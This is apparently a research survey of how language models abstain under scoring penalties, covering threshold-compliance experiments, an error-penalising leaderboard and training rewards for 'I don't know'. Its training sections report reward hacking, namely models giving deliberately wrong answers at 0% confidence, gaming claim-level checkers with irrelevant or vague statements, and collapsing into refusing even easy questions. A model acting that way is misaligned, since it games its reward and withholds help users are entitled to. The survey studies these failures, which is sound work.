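| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
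|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check lowers every model's score on this measure, by 13 points for Grok 4, so a developer who cares about ordinary accuracy would leave the check out. When the rule is stated, the check raises every model's score.

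This result has two causes. A penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, even when the model isn't told about the penalty, as the second column shows. Abstaining has no benefit at L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in the third column come from that replacement, since abstaining cannot raise accuracy. Stating the rule lets a system determine which of the two checks to use.

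Stating the rule also helped the models without any check. At L = 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 became 9 points more accurate once it knew that only correct answers counted, so under the hidden rule it had been keeping back some answers that were right. (The check has a cost the table leaves out, since it calls the model three times per question.)

The models did worse at higher penalties because, although they generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, they didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score below zero at L = 3 means that a model was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it answered, despite being told to answer only when it was over 75% sure.

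A negative score doesn't show whether the model overestimated its chances of answering correctly but followed the rule, or estimated them reasonably well but ignored the rule.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, set out to separate these failures in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Following a stated threshold profitably requires three things:

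1. Abstaining has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being correct.
3. The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

Moon tested 12 small open models from successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. In a second version, Moon added one line asking the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of the questions, and it includes two larger checkpoints that were not among the 12.

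| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final stage | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final stage | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

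At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. It raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when Moon stated no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 points with it.

The jump from 20% to 91% came mostly from showing the models a reply they were allowed to give. An evaluator who looked only at the jump could easily mistake it for caution about the 75% threshold. Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold's value. At t = 0.75, the models abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases.

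Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and two other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. A lack of room to go higher doesn't explain these small increases, though it might for models that already abstained on 93% of questions.

A model can, in principle, abstain at a flat rate and still follow the rule. If it estimates that nearly all of its answers are less than 50% likely to be right, it should decline nearly all of them at every threshold. This would fit OLMo 3's behaviour with the added line, although such estimates would be too low. The models' behaviour without the line is harder to reconcile with the rule. They declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one model. No fixed estimate of the chance of being right can justify both decisions, though the estimate might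 have shifted with the wording, which Moon's design can't rule out.

To test the second requirement on its own, Moon gave each model a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, it should give the answer when t = 0.5 and abstain when t = 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037.

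Part of that failure may come from the models' own judgment of the answer, which Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted about as heavily as the stated probability. Removing the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, raised the average to 0.182. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better still with the questions included, at 0.46 and 0.31, but the table shows that the threshold had little effect on their decisions about their own answers. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers won't necessarily do so when it has to supply one of them.

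The evidence on the third requirement is weaker. Moon compared the models' abstentions with P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. At the same number of abstentions, the models withheld correct answers somewhat more often than a rule based on P(True) would have. The result changed with the grader and with how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts, so it doesn't support a firm conclusion about how well the models use the information they have.

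### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, a developer can. Moon had each model give its best guess, measured P(True), and adjusted it using questions with known answers, so that answers scored at 70% were correct about 70% of the time. A separate step then released the answer only if the adjusted score was above t. With this method, raising t can never increase the number of answers released.

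The table compares it with the added "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 models. Gains are on the scale where abstaining earns t, so always abstaining gives a gain of 0. The last column shows what a model with the same knowledge would gain if it answered exactly the questions it got right.

| t | Answered: added line | Answered: external threshold | Gain: added line | Gain: external threshold | Gain: perfect choice |
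|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5 the external threshold clearly did better, mainly because it let the model answer many more questions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be conclusive, and at 0.9 neither method scored much better than abstaining on every question. Even at its best, the external threshold achieved well under half of the possible gain, which suggests that P(True) is a mediocre guide to which answers are right.

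It also depends on fitting the correction on the right questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes more obscure facts, the models scored worse at t = 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious but still did well at t = 0.5. Developers seldom know in advance whether users will ask about more or less obscure facts than the fitting questions did.

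Moon's main results come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with four related recipes, and all the questions were short and factual. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and size may well matter. With no added line, the larger OLMo 2 32B scored higher at t = 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 small models did. Kalai and colleagues' four commercial models also responded more to the threshold than the small ones did, even though their scores were poor.

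### Larger models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of instructed thresholds on larger models. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The model had to pick an option and privately rate its chance of being right. It then had to give the option's number or, if its rating was below a stated threshold, reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

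Abstention rose with the threshold and also depended on the model's confidence. The team measured confidence separately, using the probabilities each model gave to the four options in an earlier round without a fifth option, adjusted to match the model's accuracy. In GPT-4o, this confidence and the instructed threshold influenced the decision about equally. In Moon's small models, by contrast, the threshold hardly mattered.

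GPT-4o still didn't follow the instruction closely. The fitted formula for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain is roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold it comfortably exceeded. By the same formula, it needed about 82% confidence to have an even chance of answering at a 50% threshold, and at a 90% threshold it would usually abstain even when fully confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* picks out another striking figure from the experiment: GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a 10% threshold. Choosing among four options at random gives a 25% chance, so at that threshold it should never have abstained.

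GPT-4o was therefore too cautious, whereas the four models in Kalai and colleagues' study answered too often. This may be because the two instructions described abstaining differently. Kumaran and colleagues described it as asking an all-knowing adviser, which sounds attractive, and attached no points to it. The models also weighed confidence against the threshold differently. In DeepSeek, a one-point rise in confidence offset about a one-point rise in the threshold, as it should, while in Gemma it offset only two thirds of a point.

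The prompt's wording was a problem here too. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a 100% threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues also give the best evidence that models have an internal level of confidence to which a threshold can be applied. They found a direction in Gemma's internal activity that separated confident answers from unconfident ones, then pushed the activity along it while the model answered. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of this effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the options, and less from changes in how it turned confidence into a decision.

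In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) found that the wording of the instruction again mattered more than the penalty for newer commercial models. They took multiple-choice mathematics questions, removed the correct option and let models abstain. On questions a model had previously answered correctly every time, raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the share of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of six models. Telling the models there might be no valid option cut that share by 8 to 30 percentage points compared with stating the penalty alone.

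This is weaker evidence that models ignore the penalty than it seems. A correct answer earned 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that has worked out the answer and found it missing from the options should abstain whatever the penalty. The experiment does show that a penalty alone doesn't prompt a model to check whether any option is acceptable.

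### A leaderboard that deducts points for errors

Several testers already use the simplest penalty, L = 1. Anthropic reported a "net score" of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. The most prominent public example is AA-Omniscience, the factual test whose hallucination rate the previous section described. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score, the Omniscience Index, as

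100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A model gets no web search and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. These instructions are close to an open rubric but leave out the confidence threshold, which is 50%. Partly correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions.

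At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which gave it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it rarely matters in practice, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

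Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, dropping questions that most models had learned to answer. This version calls the index the Net Score.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

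Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. (Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is higher here than the 4.2% Voss reported, perhaps because the questions or settings differ.)

Fable 5.1 gets about 22% of all questions wrong, calculated by subtracting its Net Score from its accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon's two figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would rank well ahead on accuracy alone, but the one-point penalty for wrong answers puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead. With a three-point penalty (L = 3), the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 2 for Fable 5.1. At L = 1, these models can now beat a strategy of always abstaining by a wide margin, which most could not do a year earlier.

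However, a side ranking may have limited influence on developers. In a post on the paper's earlier version, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests of this kind is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. Raschka (2026) reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that even Artificial Analysis's headline index uses the test's separate accuracy and hallucination figures, not the Net Score.

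### Who sets the threshold, and what counts as an answer

By the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon when the penalty L is below about 0.54 and trails it when L is higher. The choice of L therefore partly determines the ranking, and a company could pick the value that favours its own model. No single value suits every use, since someone brainstorming ideas for a quiz can tolerate more errors than someone checking a drug dose. In a talk about the paper, one of Kalai and colleagues said the penalty can be as large as the context requires. Publishing scores at several penalties would avoid the arbitrary choice and show whether a model adapts, though leaderboards tend to use a single number.

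Real users almost never state a threshold, so Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with a hidden rule resemble ordinary use more closely. A model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still bluff when someone asks for the date of a treaty without stating a threshold, because open-rubric tests don't specify what it should do by default. A developer could state a threshold in the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, though this would suit a medical or legal product better than a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues also suggest hidden-rule tests with penalties that vary with each question's stakes, to measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. These tests would require putting numbers on the harms first, which the researchers admit is difficult.

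Hedged answers cause a different problem. "It was probably 1494, but check" is neither a flat answer nor an abstention, but under a scoring rule with three categories, the grader has to put it in one of them. If the model is 60% sure, L = 3, and the grader treats the reply as an answer, its expected score is −0.6. "I don't know" gets 0, although most people would find the hedged reply more useful. A model trained on this rule would have reason to withhold a useful guess. A proper scoring rule would give the hedged reply partial credit, provided the grader could turn "probably" into a probability.

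Graders already disagree about such replies. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the main grader, a language model, classified many replies as abstentions even though they didn't abstain in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, it counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, a disagreement of that size could change a model's score by more than half a point per question.

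All of these rules also assume that the grader recognises errors. As the previous section showed, missed errors make guessing pay at lower confidence. If a grader catches only a share d of errors and credits the rest, the threshold falls from t to

1 − (1 − t)/d

or to zero if this is negative. A tester who sets L = 3 intends a threshold of 75%. With a grader that catches half of the errors, the real threshold is 50%, and with one that catches a quarter or fewer, guessing always pays. An answer key keeps d close to 1 on a benchmark of short factual questions, but raters without one can miss most errors.

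## Training models to abstain

Developers can also use the points from such a scoring rule as a training reward, so that the penalty for errors changes the model directly.

### From points to probabilities

For each training question, the model writes several replies, often eight. A checker marks each one as correct, wrong or an abstention, and the scoring rule converts the mark into a score. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reply's score, making replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

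Suppose two of the eight replies are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions.

| Points for correct, abstention, wrong | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0, −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Training with right-or-wrong marking makes both errors and abstentions less likely. Adding a one-point penalty for errors makes abstentions more likely on this question. On a question with six correct replies, one error and one abstention, the same penalty leaves the abstention 0.63 points below the average score, so the model learns to answer.

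*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered questions from four benchmarks using retrieved documents. Training that treated abstentions as errors produced 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong ones, so the model almost never abstained. Training that scored abstentions separately from errors produced 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. This lowered the share of right answers by about 8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by about 29, and the model was still more accurate than the original (37.7%).

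### Tuning the reward for "I don't know"

If a correct answer scores 1 point, an error −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r while training two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as an option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

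| r | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At r = −0.5, even a blind guess among four options does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Qwen made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions than before training, but also gave about 17 fewer right answers. The test had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

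At r = 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether and earned 0.30 points per question. It would have earned about 0.32 if it had kept the behaviour it learned at r = 0. Under this scoring rule, a model that never answers therefore earns almost as many points as a cautious but useful one.

Training can also fail because the model almost never abstains to begin with. On Hendrycks Math, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Granite originally abstained 0.03% of the time. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, Granite never abstained, although its accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%.

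Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a warm-up stage, in which the model imitated examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Granite then abstained on 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong, and got only 35% right. Per 100 problems, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than when trained without the warm-up, though the two runs also used different values of r.

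A warm-up that replaced only the answers the model had got wrong did no better. Granite then abstained so often that further training with r = −0.25 produced 81% abstentions and a score of about −22 points per 100 problems. The original model would have scored about −1 under the same rule by answering every problem.

### Full marks for abstaining

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that seems to favor abstaining on every question. A language model compares each reply with documents from the web. The reply earns 1 point if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. Unless the model being trained is certain of its answer, it can expect a higher reward for abstaining.

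The penalty on drift from the original model encourages the trained model to keep answering. Under the formula from the first section, two replies with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, while replies with lower rewards become rarer. Suppose a model originally answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, answers wrongly 9% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. On an obscure question, the figures are 1%, 94% and 5%. If training removes all the wrong answers and keeps the odds between correct answers and abstentions the same, the model will answer the easy question 99% of the time and abstain on the obscure one 83% of the time.

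The results for Qwen3-8B followed this pattern. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the often obscure PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its error rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. These figures imply that the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that share fell from about 49% to 44%. When the team told the model always to guess, its accuracy barely changed, so training hadn't removed its knowledge of the answers.

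The trained model made far fewer errors and gave only slightly fewer useful answers. But most of its remaining PopQA answers were wrong, so with a one-point penalty for each error, it would score below a model that always abstains.

### Collapse into always abstaining

The penalty on drift doesn't always prevent a collapse. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy half of its training questions right, but only 20% of the hard half. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, answering everything scores −0.70 per question, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.40. A model that starts by answering everything and can barely tell easy questions from hard ones can improve its score by answering both kinds of question less often.

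Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why a model that rarely answers may get stuck that way. Let s be the probability that the model answers. The effect of the reward on s and the drift penalty's pull back towards the original model are both proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 50% but about 0.01 when s is 1%. A model that rarely answers therefore gets little evidence that answering easy questions earns reward, and the penalty does little to pull it back.

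To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 other easy questions, which the model got right 94–97% of the time when it had to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. Training on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

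A larger 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. A developer could easily miss this collapse because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

GRPO, a common training method, causes a further problem because it divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, training therefore favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident, whatever threshold the developer intended.

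Che and colleagues built their training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested only one family of models. The results from Wei and colleagues show that collapse is not inevitable. They used a penalty of 1 point, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway, and answering everything may not have lost points on their data.

Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every training question and state its confidence. Developers apply a threshold to the stated confidence only after training, so the model can't collapse into abstaining during training.

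### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward of this kind, which they call RLCR:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the subtracted term is the Brier score of the stated probability q. The expected reward for a given answer is therefore highest when q equals the true probability p that the answer is correct, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since this increases with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

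Changing the balance between the two terms can remove that reason. The table compares the expected reward for a model that states its confidence honestly with the expected reward for one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier term alone | RLCR with double Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
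| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 |
| Deliberately wrong, 0% stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest answer that could be wrong. It also scores better with the double term whenever the model is less than 50% sure of its honest answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn to exploit such rewards. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets when it was trained on either the Brier term or a logarithmic score alone. With the double Brier term, accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. On questions with some of the source documents removed, accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under ordinary right-or-wrong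 training. Some models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence to questions they would sometimes have got right.

RLCR avoids this incentive. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several documents, Damani and colleagues report that RLCR had 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for right-or-wrong training. On six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for right-or-wrong training. Its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

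Rewards that make honesty the best policy can still differ in which mistakes they penalize most. If a model states 99% confidence in a wrong answer, right-or-wrong marking gives it 0, RLCR about −0.98, and a Brier–logarithmic hybrid that Tan and colleagues tested about −3.6. In their experiments, right-or-wrong training generally produced the most overconfident models, and rewards that penalized overconfidence more harshly shifted models towards underconfidence. The hybrid also unexpectedly reduced accuracy on the easiest third of one set of mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

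Tan and colleagues also proved that every confidence reward that can't be gamed is linked to the threshold rule in the same way as the Brier score. So choosing a confidence reward still means deciding which thresholds matter most.

### Trained abstention against a separate filter

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate system to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They ran reinforcement learning with confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested at 65% and 85%.

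One alternative was a calibrated filter, which worked like Moon's external threshold. Another was a learned selector, a copy of the model that the team trained on 8,000 marked answers to recognise correct ones. For a threshold t, the score below gives 0 for abstaining, 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error.

| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
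|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | 57% | 74% | −0.279 |
| Best of four trained versions | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | 10% | 49% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | 11% | 64% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | 10% | 43% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but the selector gave more answers on TriviaQA, with fewer errors among them. Training the selector took about two hours of computing time for three runs, compared with 24 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs.

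Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the trained models answered by only about 2 percentage points, even in the version whose reward varied with the stated threshold. This may be because a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount when all eight replies to a question are answers, so subtracting the average score removes the threshold from the training signal.

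On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, no method did better than always abstaining. The team had fitted both the filter and the selector on TriviaQA, and neither transferred well enough to make answering worthwhile. Moon had found the same problem when moving a filter between datasets.

The selector's success fits other evidence that models contain unused information about their own ignorance. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide from selected parts of a model's internal activity whether the model should answer. Across ten models, the network's decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preferences.

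### Phrases without judgment, and unreliable checkers

If a model abstains on the right questions, the answers it still gives should become more accurate. For Qwen3 4B on the medical questions, the share of these answers that were correct rose from 71% to 82% at r = 0.3. At r = −0.25, Granite's random warm-up raised abstention from 7% to 21%, but about half of the remaining answers were correct with or without the warm-up, so the model had not learned which questions to abstain on.

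Training on one fixed phrase could make this worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) used many different wordings to keep models from depending on one. Even an appropriate abstention can be unhelpful if the model adds an irrelevant explanation. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore gives extra reward when the model abstains on an unanswerable question and its explanation matches a reference. This might also make users dislike abstentions less, but someone has to write the references.

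All of these rewards also depend on the checker. If it rejects 20% of correct answers, a model that is 90% sure has only a 72% chance of earning the point, so at a 75% threshold the model would learn to abstain. Exact matching against an answer key can cause this problem. A reviewer checked 150 replies for Terven and colleagues and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. The team chose the replies to cover different kinds, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

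### Answers with many claims

Unlike a date, a biography can contain 20 claims, some of which the model knows and some of which it has made up. Answering "I don't know" would omit the claims it knows. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with VeriScore, which combines the share of claims that web sources support with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected number. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average VeriScore on long answers from 65.6 to 30.2.

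Rewarding only error-free answers encourages models to say less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is error-free 36% of the time, and one with five claims 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward produced short, uninformative answers when the penalty on drift was too weak. With suitable settings, it cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6 but hardly changed the number of correct claims (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

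When the team used VeriScore as the reward, giving partial credit for each supported claim, models learned to add true but irrelevant facts or to make vague statements that were hard to get wrong. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with this reward, but only to 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward.

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, both rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to about 68 but left Qwen3-8B's almost unchanged. The team's own method checks the claims in each step of a model's written reasoning against web sources and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften claims from unreliable steps, and the model learns from the result. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6. Some of the gain may reflect errors in VeriScore, which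 the team used both to label the training data and to measure the result.

Letting a model soften its claims creates another loophole, because it can hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows one hedge per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one. This discourages blanket hedging, but because the penalty counts phrases from a fixed list, it also applies to informative hedges over the limit.

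Checking every claim would still not determine which facts belong in an answer, how much detail is useful or whether a vague sentence is good enough. VeriScore addresses part of this by setting an expected number of correct claims, which amounts to choosing how long a good answer should be. Developers can leave the rest to a judge model, but its preferences then become part of the reward. In an example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a judge model's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. When they trained Qwen3-8B on that judge's scores, the share of wrong claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.
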